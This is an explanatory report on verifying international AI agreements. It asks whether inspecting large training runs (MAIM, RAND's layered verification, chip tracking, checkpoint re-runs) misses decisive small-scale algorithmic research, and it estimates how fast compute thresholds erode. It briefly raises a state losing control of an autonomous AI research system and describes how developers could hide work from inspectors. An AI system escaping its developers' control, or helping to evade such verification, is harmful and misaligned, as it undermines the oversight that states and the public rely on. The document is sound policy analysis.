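# Algorithmic research and small experiments as a gap in the inspection of AI training runs

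## What a frontier research programme consists of and why states want to inspect it

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable models of its day. Its developer first tests changes to the model's design, data and training procedure in a long series of experiments, most of them small. The developer then uses the changes that worked in one large training run, which occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. Many proposals to restrain a race to superintelligence, meaning AI systems that vastly exceed human abilities at nearly all cognitive tasks, focus on the large run. They would have states report such runs, open them to inspectors, or sabotage a rival's. This leaves open whether a state that may inspect its rival's large training runs has seen the work that leads to superintelligence.

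Both kinds of work use computing power, or "compute". The word can mean either total operations or hardware capacity, which *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) treats separately. Total operations are counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly a single addition or multiplication. Capacity is the number of operations per second that the available chips can perform. An Nvidia H100, a common standard of comparison for AI chips, has a peak capacity of about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision.

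The number of operations a project uses can be a poor guide to the hardware it needs. By Barnett's estimates, developing ZeRO, a way of spreading a training job over many chips, took hardware with the capacity of about fifty H100s but so few operations that an inspector who counts operations would overlook it. Developing the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, took about 4×10^19 FLOP on a single machine with less than a tenth of one H100's capacity, so an inspector who counts chips would overlook it. One H100 running at 40% of its peak could repeat all the Transformer experiments in little more than a day.

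### From an idea to a product

An optimizer is the rule by which training adjusts a model's parameters (the numbers that the model learns) after each batch of text. AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for language models. In 2024 Keller Jordan and colleagues proposed a replacement, Muon, which evens out the adjustment to each matrix of parameters so that a few strong directions do not dominate the rest. Two years later the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its largest model with Muon. Developers keep the work between a proposal and its use in a large model mostly private, but several groups have published their experiments with Muon, and these give a fair picture of that work. The FLOP figures for the runs described here come from the rule that training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text (a word or a piece of one).

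The first test only has to show that an idea works at all. *Accelerating Muon with Spectral Residual Correction* (2026) tested a variant of Muon called AIMuon on GPT-2-small, a model of about 124 million parameters, using some 2.5 billion tokens of text. One such run takes about 2×10^18 FLOP, or perhaps ten minutes on the eight H100s used. The loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, was 3.1945 with AIMuon and 3.1980 with plain Muon. The gain is very small but probably real, because each run was repeated with three random seeds and the results varied by only about 0.0005.

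Researchers next use ablations to find out which part of a method is responsible for its results. They remove or change one component, hold everything else fixed, and train again. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this with a decade of language-model improvements, swapping out activation functions, positional encodings, normalisation and optimizers one at a time on a small Transformer. Such work can take very little compute. The same paper compares whole designs on models of at most 29 million parameters, with measurements starting at 10^16 FLOP, or half a minute on one H100.

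A hyperparameter sweep takes more runs. Hyperparameters are settings that the researchers choose and the model does not learn, such as the learning rate, which fixes the size of each adjustment to the model. In a sweep, researchers train the same model repeatedly with different settings. The tables in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) list at least 27 runs of Muon on one 130-million-parameter model, each of about 2×10^18 FLOP, and then further series with twice and four times as much text. One bad learning rate raised the loss from 3.464 to 3.491. That increase is nearly eight times the gain from AIMuon in a similar though not identical set-up, so a comparison between two optimizers means little until researchers have tuned both.

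Researchers then climb a ladder of sizes. For *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), they ran a fine-grained sweep at 100 million parameters, checked the chosen settings at 500 million, and went on to models of one, two and four billion. The largest run took about 10^21 FLOP. One purpose of the ladder is to fit a scaling law, an empirical formula that relates loss to compute. A common form is

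L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

where C is training compute, E is a floor that no amount of compute will get below, and A and α are constants that the researchers estimate from the smaller runs. With those in hand they can predict the loss of a run that they have not yet paid for.

The other purpose is to catch ideas whose effect changes with model size. In the AIMuon experiments, a competing optimizer, MONA, did clearly worse than plain Muon on GPT-2-small but slightly better on a model of 600 million parameters, though the second result is weak because it comes from a single seed. A team that stopped at the first test would have rejected MONA. Ideas can also fail as models grow. DeepSeek's researchers found that hyper-connections, a promising way of widening the channel between a model's layers, often made training numerically unstable when they stacked many layers. *mHC* (2025) describes tests of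 their repaired version on models of 3, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and on a separate 3-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens to see how the repair held up over a long run.

Before the final run there may be a larger validation run, big enough to expose problems that did not appear in the ladder. For Muon this run produced Moonlight, which *MuonAll* (2025) describes. Moonlight has 16 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token, and its training on 5.7 trillion tokens took about 10^23 FLOP. Part of the invention came from this scaling-up, because Jingyuan Liu and colleagues had to alter Muon to make it work at that size. They added weight decay, a standard way to limit the growth of parameters, and rescaled Muon's updates.

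The final training run produces the released model. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on its V4 series, the larger model activates 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters per token, and its main training covered 33 trillion tokens. That comes to about 10^25 FLOP, roughly five million times the compute of the first test on GPT-2-small. The run used both Muon and the repaired hyper-connections. In further training, DeepSeek built separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields, then taught a single model to imitate them all.

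| Stage | Example | FLOP for one run | Time on one H100 at 40% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny test | AIMuon on GPT-2-small | 2×10^18 | 1.3 hours |
| Ablation | Small Transformers | from 10^16 | from half a minute |
| Hyperparameter sweep | Muon at 130 million parameters | 2×10^18 | 1.4 hours |
| Runs of growing size | Muon at 4 billion parameters (top of the ladder) | 10^21 | 5 weeks |
| Validation run | Moonlight | 10^23 | 8 years |
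| Final training run | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10^25 | 770 years |

Ten thousand H100s would complete the final run in about four weeks. The first three stages fit on one machine with eight chips, and even testing a thousand ideas with a 27-run sweep each would use only about half a percent of the final run's compute. The middle stages need more, and ten validation runs the size of Moonlight would use a tenth as much compute as the final run. Real programmes are also messier than the table. Barnett points out that published figures leave out failed experiments and early exploration, and that proving an innovation at scale often takes much more compute than inventing it.

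### How to measure an improvement

All this work produces algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that lower the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Barnett cites an estimate that this compute falls by a factor of about three each year.

The usual measure of a single improvement is the compute-equivalent gain. If a new method needs only C/f compute to match what the old method achieves with C, the gain is f. In the experiments in *Muon* (2025), Muon reached any given loss with 48 to 52% of the operations that AdamW required, so f was between 1.9 and 2.1. At f = 2, a developer who would have needed 10^25 FLOP with AdamW can get the same model with 5×10^24, or use the full 10^25 to get a model that would have required 2×10^25 with AdamW.

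Improvements can also be combined. Four separate twofold gains would multiply to 16 and reduce the compute needed for that first model to about 6×10^23 FLOP. A rule that required inspection above 10^24 FLOP would have covered the original run but would miss this one, although the two models are equally capable. In practice, the combined gain is smaller than the product. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the improvements they had tested singly, the total gain over an older type of network was 7.9, compared with 21.7 from multiplying the single gains. They also write the gain as a function, f(C), because the same method may reduce compute by a different factor at a different size of run. Researchers who measure a gain on a tiny model therefore need to test it on progressively larger models to learn whether it holds there.

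Some improvements are made after training and require no new large training run, such as better ways of prompting a model or letting it use tools. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and colleagues measure such an improvement by looking for a published case in which a smaller model with it outperforms a larger model without it. If the smaller model took 10^22 FLOP to train and the larger one 5×10^22, the improvement is worth at least a fivefold increase in training compute.

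### Why states want to look inside

States want to inspect a rival's research programme because they fear what the rival might do with the result. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons fast enough to dominate every other state, and might even undo nuclear deterrence. Promises of peaceful use would not reassure its rivals. A rival might also lose control of its system, which would endanger its allies as well as its enemies. Governments with these fears have to guess if they cannot see into each other's projects, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect poor visibility to push them towards early or mistaken attacks.

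Compute is the obvious thing to inspect. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, observe that people can easily copy and share data, algorithms and trained models, whereas chips are physical objects from a highly concentrated supply chain. A large training run needs thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power, so outsiders can detect and measure it. Sastry and colleagues count algorithmic progress among the limits of this approach. Algorithms are hard to inspect, as well as hard to control, because they are information rather than physical objects.

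The best-known scheme that builds on such visibility is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in early 2025 with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM a state threatens to disable a rival's AI project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack. The threatened actions escalate from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres, and then to wider hostilities. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat is credible because frontier development needs data centres so large and hot that they are hard to put underground.

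Sabotage on a false alarm could start a war, so MAIM also includes transparency. States would discuss their red lines, verify where chips are, and let inspectors assisted by AI tools into data centres. MAIM's proponents hope that the threat of sabotage will give each side a reason to accept these inspections, and that verification will eventually replace much of the spying.

MAIM's central red line is an "intelligence recursion", by which Hendrycks and Khoja mean fully autonomous AI research and development, unlike today's AI-assisted research. Hendrycks has given the example of thousands of AI systems doing such research. The red line is defined by this activity rather than by a FLOP threshold. The AI systems would devise algorithmic improvements like Muon, run the ablations and sweeps, and decide what to test at larger scale. Any final training run would come after this work, and there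 might not be one.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that favours a halt to frontier development, doubts that anyone could police such a line. Its *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that AI systems take over research gradually, so a state could approach full autonomy in steps too small to justify an attack. MIRI also finds the argument for inspection circular, because a state needs inspectors to learn whether a rival has crossed the line, but gets them by threatening to punish a crossing that it cannot yet detect. A state that waits until recursive self-improvement is working would be responding about as late as it could.

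Hendrycks and Khoja answer that under most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act, and that deterrence has never needed exact lines. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure without saying how destructive, and rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold. This is a fair reply on how precisely a state must word its threat, but a weaker one on how it would detect that the line had been crossed. A vague line against cyberattacks can work because everyone notices when the power grid goes down, but nothing so visible happens when AI systems take over the last part of an experiment from human researchers. MIRI would move the line to activities that outsiders can watch more easily, such as making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres, and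 accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

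## The case that inspecting large training runs is enough

A large training run is much easier to watch than a gradual handover of research to AI systems, and it produces a model that somebody can test. Most detailed proposals for verifying an AI agreement build on this. Taken to its conclusion, this reasoning implies that a state does not need to know what its rival's researchers discover, as long as it can be sure that nobody uses the discoveries to train a model beyond what the agreement allows.

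### How an inspection would work

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American think tank RAND, gives the fullest account of the mechanics. In its account, inspectors have to establish that everything a developer declares is true and permitted, and that the developer has left nothing out. A developer could fail to declare some of the work in a known data centre, or an entire data centre.

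Every organisation that owns or uses a large cluster of AI chips first declares where the cluster is and what has run on it, including the trained models, the data and the code. Inspectors then visit. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), the MIRI researchers Scher and Thiergart think states could start these visits at once, since they require only people to count the chips, and cameras to check that the chips stay put. Inspectors skip sites with too few AI chips for a large run. The cut-off has to be fairly low because developers are learning to spread one run over several sites, and Scher and Thiergart worry about sites with as few as 5,000 chips.

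To find undeclared data centres, supporters of this view would rather follow the chips than search for buildings. The supply chain makes this easier because it depends on a few companies. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at those few factories could register each new chip and follow it to a monitored site. Chips already sold are harder to locate. The research group Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but has identified the buildings that house only 15% of them, in a search that covered only large sites.

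Next comes the bookkeeping. Each site logs what its chips did, and the inspectors compare the chip-hours available with the chip-hours that the declared work needed. If the declared work explains nearly all of them, too few remain for a secret run above the threshold. The basic sum, which *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives for cloud providers, is

compute = peak FLOP/s × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

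where utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually reach. Ten thousand H100s that run for thirty days at 40% utilisation perform about 10^25 FLOP, roughly the size of DeepSeek's final run. Cloud providers already collect some of the necessary records for billing and fraud detection, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

Utilisation is the awkward term. Baker and colleagues give a range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and how well the engineers have fitted one to the other. A developer that claims to run its chips inefficiently may be telling the truth or may be doing something else with them. One of the paper's solutions is to credit each declared job only with the hours it would need if run well:

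chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation)

If the ten thousand H100s ran at 40% utilisation but the inspectors assume 50%, they will account for only about 5.8 million of the 7.2 million chip-hours used. The other 1.4 million will look suspicious even though nobody hid anything. If the inspectors assume too low a figure, they will miss real gaps. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors estimate the best utilisation achievable in practice, help honest developers reach it, and compare the result with physical measurements.

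Those measurements can also help distinguish training from other work. Chips training a model together must keep exchanging the parameter adjustments they compute, which creates heavy traffic between them. A finished model that answers users can run on a small group of chips, with little more than text passing in and out. Large training runs also draw high power steadily over long periods. Inspectors could therefore fit power meters to the servers and taps to the cables between them.

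Scher and Thiergart doubt that outside readings like these would work against a state determined to deceive inspectors. They put more hope in a physical limit on the network. Groups of, say, 128 chips would keep fast links among themselves, but the links between groups would be fast enough to carry text and far too slow for efficient training across the whole site. Inspectors would have less to interpret because the site could not do much large-scale training. The limit would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the developer's code.

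A more direct check is to repeat some of the work. Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the half-trained model, at intervals during a run. Inspectors pick pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random, start from the earlier one with the declared code and data, and see whether training takes them to something close to the later one. If a fraction f of the segments is false and a false segment always fails the test, then n checks find at least one with probability

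1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5% of the record were false, sixty checks would expose it about 95% of the time, but inspectors would probably miss a handful of false segments in a long record. Chips also introduce small random differences, so even an honest record can be reproduced only approximately. A forged record might be reproducible too, so Baker and colleagues add further tests, such as whether the developer fed in its data in a verifiably random order and whether each checkpoint shows signs of having memorised the most recent training text.

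Neither side would want the other to do this on its own machines. Baker and colleagues propose a "trusted cluster", a small facility where the inspecting side supplies and operates the chips while the inspected side controls the building and everything that leaves it. The cluster could take in a great deal of secret material but would need to release little more than a pass or a fail. Researchers have since tried to reduce how much equipment both sides must trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all the data that enters and leaves a cluster, as raw evidence for later checks, but it does not deal with undeclared clusters.

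The people who work on a training run would be a separate source of evidence. By Baker and colleagues' count, OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 with work on its first Gemini models. A state that cheated on that scale would need many of its own engineers to keep the secret despite protected whistleblower channels, interviews with inspectors and foreign intelligence gathering.

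### The large run as a chokepoint

Inspection focuses on large runs because the most capable models have so far come from them. Baker and colleagues describe frontier development as an industrial undertaking on the scale of billions of dollars, and think this remains true despite efficient models such as DeepSeek's R1. Hendrycks and Khoja also say the necessary hardware costs billions of dollars. They argue that data centres are difficult to build underground. They were discussing protection from attack rather than secrecy, but a data centre above ground is also difficult to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts. That is enough power for about 10,000 H100s, which would take about a month to complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP.

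A supporter of run-level inspection can concede that research is far harder to see than a large training run. Muon began as a proposal that anyone could test on one machine in minutes. But a slightly lower loss on GPT-2-small threatens nobody, and the optimizer mattered to the balance between states only when a developer used it in a highly capable model, which in DeepSeek's case took about 10^25 FLOP. An inspector at that run would have found the same model whether DeepSeek had invented Muon, read about it or stolen it. Large runs are a chokepoint because a state that wants to build a frontier model still needs a big cluster, wherever its ideas come from. If some improvements change in value as models grow, a developer may not know how useful they are until it tries them in a large run.

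Baker and colleagues choose the same target by comparing the resources that AI development uses. The ideal resource for inspectors has few uses outside large-scale AI and takes up a lot of space. Electricity infrastructure is large but serves everybody, while algorithms are specialised enough but fit on a memory stick. High-end AI chips meet both criteria reasonably well, so inspectors can account for them with less intrusion into a country's other activities.

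Intrusion matters because states will not sign an agreement that gives away their secrets. Inspecting research directly would mean looking at plans, unfinished code and failed experiments, and a rival could learn a lot from these even if all of the work was permitted. A check on a large run can in principle reveal only a yes or a no. But the declarations behind that answer include the trained model and the code, which are among the most valuable things a developer owns, so the check is less intrusive only as long as the trusted cluster, or whatever replaces it, keeps them from leaking.

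Inspecting only large runs also has the advantage of leaving small users alone. The RAND paper covers work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months, which excludes nearly every university and start-up. Baker and colleagues see this exclusion partly as a protection against government overreach. They also admit that a frontier model might be dangerous even if no one runs it at large scale, and that most of their methods would not reliably catch small-scale use.

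### What inspectors could verify, and how soon

Very little of this equipment exists in a form that would stand up to a hostile state. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025), a report led from Oxford University, judges that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing if they adopted them today, but could after five years of serious effort. Elsewhere the report says "within a few years". One workable scheme would need purpose-built verification devices in the data centres and a separate data centre, verified by both sides, to run the confidential checks.

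Their estimate is more robust than it first appears, because they deliberately assumed bad conditions. They supposed that developers can split training across many sites with little loss, that algorithms improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence services use the same chips for secret work. Under those assumptions, inspectors have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. The report therefore supports the technical feasibility of inspection, but the scheme they found feasible covers much more than a few giant runs.

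Baker and colleagues set no date. They count six largely independent layers of verification, any one of which could be enough on its own if fully built:

| Layer | What it relies on | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip security | Chips that keep signed records of their own work | Current chips are probably too easy to hack |
| Network taps | Data copied from the links between chips | Nobody can yet prove from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared program |
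| Analogue sensors | Power and similar readings, combined with re-runs | Utilisation is hard to estimate, and forged records need better tests |
| Whistleblowers | Staff who report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Staff who give violations away | Depends on how well they lie |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted communications | Results are uncertain and hard to show to others |

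States could use the last three layers fairly soon. The technical layers need years of engineering, and the on-chip layer may also need new chips. Individual researchers on small budgets have broken the security features of leading chip companies several times. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Devices attached from outside would avoid that cost, but factories might have to produce millions of them. One of the main lines of work on such devices received only $4.1 million in grants in 2024, according to the paper.

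Scher and Thiergart seem more hopeful about speed. They think states could verify many agreements even if the need arose very soon, though they also say that the vast majority of the methods they review need years of development. They expect access to make up for missing technology, because a government that lets foreign inspectors into its data centres can do without some of the specialised hardware. They also think one type of guard processor, which would sit beside each AI chip and monitor or restrict it, could be ready to fit to existing chips after less than two years of design and testing. In March 2026, MIRI's *Summary* of their report still listed faster algorithms, distributed training and the difficulty of classifying chip activity against a determined opponent among the core problems.

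How soon inspections could start therefore depends mostly on how much intrusion governments will tolerate. A rough version that relies on intrusive visits could start quickly. A version that protects each side's secrets is years away, and that protection is one of the main attractions of inspecting training runs.

### What would prove the argument wrong

Run-level inspection is enough only if dangerous capabilities stay above the compute threshold. A single model trained below the threshold with the same dangerous abilities as the models above it would show that it isn't enough. Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today will take 10^24 in about two years. States can lower the threshold to keep up. Koopmanschap and Barten think that monitoring declared sites would still work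 at a lower threshold, because inspectors watch every chip there regardless, and that tracking new chips would mostly still work too. The search for hidden sites would no longer work, because a month-long run of 10^24 FLOP needs only about a thousand H100s, a tenth of the number that satellites can reliably find.

Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed threshold can work indefinitely. They want inspection to cover the most advanced systems for long enough that governments can prepare defences before the same abilities spread. They mention that governments needing more time could take the costly step of restricting the production of AI hardware and perhaps also "computationally expensive AI algorithmic experiments". Restricting experiments would extend the rules from large runs to some of the research behind them, which is a significant concession in the leading account of run-level inspection.

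The argument also fails if a large new run stops being necessary to produce a dangerous system. A system might instead become dangerous through changes made after training, or through many smaller jobs that each stayed below the threshold. Scher and Thiergart analyze only the main training run and say that future agreements may also have to cover later training and the everyday use of models. This is a particular problem for MAIM because its red line is AI systems that carry out research on their own, and a state could cross it with models that inspectors had already seen and approved. Jason Ross Arnold's objection to MAIM, that a sudden jump in capability might take rivals by surprise, is strongest in this case.

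Inspectors must also be able to tell what a run is doing. The natural test is to have a skilled team try to get a large undeclared run past them, and Baker and colleagues want such trials before anyone relies on the technical layers. Repeated successes against the best available checks would refute the idea, though a single success would not. One known weakness is that the check for randomly ordered data does not work when a model generates its own training material as it learns, as happens in some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

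*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measurements on Nvidia chips suggesting that power readings alone limit hidden computation only weakly, but that inspectors who can also re-run declared work under the strictest conditions could lower the limit to about 6% of a site's declared capacity. That margin may be tolerable for a rule about final training runs. In a month of work on ten thousand H100s, 6% is roughly 6×10^23 FLOP, which is far too little to repeat DeepSeek's final run but enough for about 300,000 training runs of 2×10^18 FLOP, the size of a first test on GPT-2-small.

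## The case that the decisive research escapes run inspection

A margin big enough for hundreds of thousands of small experiments is harmless only if those experiments cannot decide the race, and Jason Ross Arnold thinks they might. His essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* appeared in August 2025 in AI Frontiers, an online magazine that Dan Hendrycks edits. Arnold finds MAIM compelling but doubts that the United States and China could see enough of each other's progress to make it work.

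Arnold calls compute, chips and data centres the "big three" signs that MAIM would have states watch, and he considers them poor guides to how close a rival is to superintelligence. He would add a "second big three" of new algorithms, new architectures (the overall designs of models) and more efficient ways of learning from data. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, American officials who watched only hardware might suspect a dash for superintelligence, and that false alarm could start a conflict. They might also miss a powerful new architecture, which could leave them no time to respond. Arnold also expects progress to come in bursts and from many laboratories at once, which would strain any intelligence service.

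To follow new algorithms, though, a state needs access to the laboratory or a spy inside. Arnold warns that spying could escalate the conflict, since anyone who learns how far a rival has progressed may also learn how to match that progress. He calls for concrete new measures that cover algorithms but does not propose any.

### What DeepSeek-R1 shows

Arnold's main example is R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek came close to matching OpenAI's o1 within months, with far less money and infrastructure than American developers needed for their frontier models. It attributed much of this to better algorithms. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

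The example supports less than Arnold needs, because DeepSeek still did a large training run. It made R1 by further training V3, a big general-purpose model. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 study by Aaron Scher of MIRI, cites an estimate of 3.8×10^24 FLOP for a later version of V3. A run of that size would keep a thousand H100s busy for nearly four months. Inspectors would have had reason to look at it under a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, but not under one of 10^25. R1 also drew on years of earlier research, much of it public, and perhaps on rival models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, suggests that DeepSeek's quick success is less mysterious if it involved a lot of distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one).

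DeepSeek was also catching up, which takes less compute than leading. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress at the frontier mainly to compute, which grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 over the period studied, while improvements shared across the industry made training only 7.5 times more efficient. Technique mattered much more below the frontier, where the compute that developers needed to reach the same capability varied by a factor of up to 61. Chips therefore seem to be a fairly good guide to who is ahead, but a poor guide to who can match a level already reached by someone else. An agreement to prevent dangerous models has to account for followers too, so Arnold's warning still applies, but R1 does not show that a small team with clever ideas can overtake everyone.

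DeepSeek had released V3 openly the month before R1, so R1 was not the product of a hidden programme either. Inspection did not fail in this case, because there were no inspectors in DeepSeek's data centres. The Americans failed largely because they did not pay enough attention. If anything, that makes espionage look like a less reliable substitute for inspection.

Run-level inspection would probably have missed the step from V3 to R1. Scher believes that training after the main run took less than a tenth of the main run's compute for the vast majority of the models he studied. If that also holds for R1, the stage that made it a rival to o1 would have fallen below a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, even though V3's training exceeded it.

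### Three claims that need different answers

People who say that research escapes inspection may mean any of three things. One is that better methods will bring a dangerous model below the compute threshold. Inspectors would then see a run of a permitted size and have no grounds to object. If the developer needed only a small, unmonitored cluster, inspectors would not see the run. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, treats these as separate problems, because lowering the threshold does not help with unmonitored clusters. Barnett thinks that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

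Another claim, that a whole research programme can consist of jobs below the threshold, has good support. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites Barnett's earlier finding that developing about half of the innovations in two leading models took hardware equivalent to fewer than eight H100s. At a large site, inspectors would see thousands of small jobs that together explained the chip-hours used. They could add up the compute but could not infer from the total whether the developer had learned anything important. They would not visit a small laboratory at all. Researchers who wanted to confirm their results at larger scale would need more compute, which Scher points out would make them easier to detect.

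Such a programme produces knowledge, which is not dangerous until somebody uses it to build or improve a system. Its discoveries might make a dangerous model possible below the threshold. Critics of inspection have a third concern, which is that the developer might instead save the discoveries for a large run, so that a run under inspection uses methods the inspectors have never seen.

Suppose that an agreement allows runs up to 10^24 FLOP, and that one developer has secretly found ways to train any given model with a tenth of the compute. Inspectors could confirm that the developer ran the declared code on the declared chips for the declared time. The run would pass, and it would produce a model that everyone else thought required 10^25 FLOP. Inspectors who read the code might notice an unfamiliar optimizer, but the more an agreement protects trade secrets, the less of the code they would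 see. A trusted cluster that reports only whether the run is within the limit would not reveal new methods. Tests could expose the model's abilities, but only after it had been trained.

A secret stock of better training methods would also help a state that decided to break an agreement openly. On 100,000 H100s, a forbidden run of 10^26 FLOP takes about a month. If the secret methods made training ten times more efficient, an equally capable model would take about three days. A rival that planned to sabotage the run would have a tenth of the time it expected.

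These hidden gains are harder to manage than public ones. When methods improve publicly, states can see roughly how fast the compute needed for a given model is falling and lower the threshold to match, but they cannot adjust it for a discovery that only one of them knows about.

### How fast a threshold wears away

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the paper that introduced MAIM, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare AI chips to uranium. A bomb needs kilograms of fissile material no matter how good its designers are, whereas the compute needed for a given model keeps falling. How long a threshold lasts depends on the initial margin and how fast the required compute falls.

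Let R be the compute that a dangerous model needs today divided by the threshold, and let g be the factor by which better methods cut that need each year. After t years the model needs R/g^t times the threshold. It reaches the threshold when

years = ln(R) ÷ ln(g)

If a dangerous model would take 10^26 FLOP today and the threshold is 10^24, then R is 100. The threshold lasts 4.2 years if g is 3, 2.6 years if g is 6, and 1.1 years if g is 60. A wider margin buys less time than one might expect:

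| Yearly gain (g) | R = 10 | R = 100 | R = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 16 | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 60 | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

The column for R = 10 also shows that states would have to cut the threshold tenfold to keep their margin about every two years at the slowest rate and every seven months at the fastest. Two cuts would take a threshold of 10^24 FLOP down to 10^22, which ten H100s can reach in about a month.

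The threefold figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results showing how well 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text from Wikipedia and a standard collection called Penn Treebank. They fitted a scaling law in which each passing year has the same effect as a larger model and more training text. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given score halved every 8.4 months, a factor of 2.7 a year, which people usually round to three. The 95% confidence interval corresponds to yearly factors of about 1.8 to 6.3, which is presumably the source of the "2-6x" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The study covers only pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, so it leaves out the later training that turned V3 into R1.

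The sixfold figure is from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They used scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, and assumed that

capability = k·ln(training compute) + b

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that the same developer had trained in the same way. Any remaining improvement over time counted as a rise in b. At the frontier b rose by 0.297 a year, and k averaged 0.168, which gives a yearly gain of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

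The weak point is k, the factor by which methods improve each year. The researchers had enough data for only three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The two older families give values of about 5 and 4, but Llama 3.1 gives 20, which the researchers cannot explain. Their full range for k is 1 to 50. At 1, methods do not improve at all, and the threshold lasts indefinitely.

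Scher's method is simpler and gives the highest figures. For each of several levels on an index of ten benchmarks, he picked out the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. In his main results, the yearly gains range from about 2 to nearly 30,000, depending on the level, with a median of 16. An average weighted toward the levels he trusted came to nearly 60. His best guess is 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

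Rohin Shah, a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected that such a wide spread shows the method is unreliable. He added that developers of newer models are more likely to have tuned them to the benchmarks. He initially blamed the high figures on two inefficient models, but withdrew that claim after Scher removed both and still got an average of 44 and a median of 16. Shah also agreed that 3 is too low for this kind of progress. When he was in effect asked to bet, he predicted that the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall about thirteenfold in the year to September 2026.

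Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Scher measures "catch-up progress", or how quickly others can match an existing capability with less compute. His figures therefore include gains from distillation, which can be very large. In an early case described by Epoch AI, researchers kept 97% of a model's capabilities with about 3% of the original training compute. The *Rosetta Stone* paper excludes distilled models from its main estimate. Scher also scores reasoning models at their highest effort, so a model can appear efficient because it uses less compute in training and more in answering.

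States would gain much more time from a compute threshold if they adopted it before anyone trained a dangerous model, because distillation needs a stronger model to copy. If an agreement has kept everyone from training a dangerous model, nobody can distil one, and a rate as high as 60 probably exaggerates the danger. If somebody trained such a model before the agreement, or cheats once and lets it spread, the catch-up rate becomes the relevant one.

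The rate may also depend on the size of the run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that only about a 2.6-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 was independent of scale. At that pace, a hundredfold margin would last about fifty years. Assuming that pace is extreme, because methods that work best in huge runs can still help in smaller ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large runs because they kept making their runs larger. Under a lasting limit on compute, they might look for methods that get more out of small runs, in which case a threshold would encourage research that undermines it.

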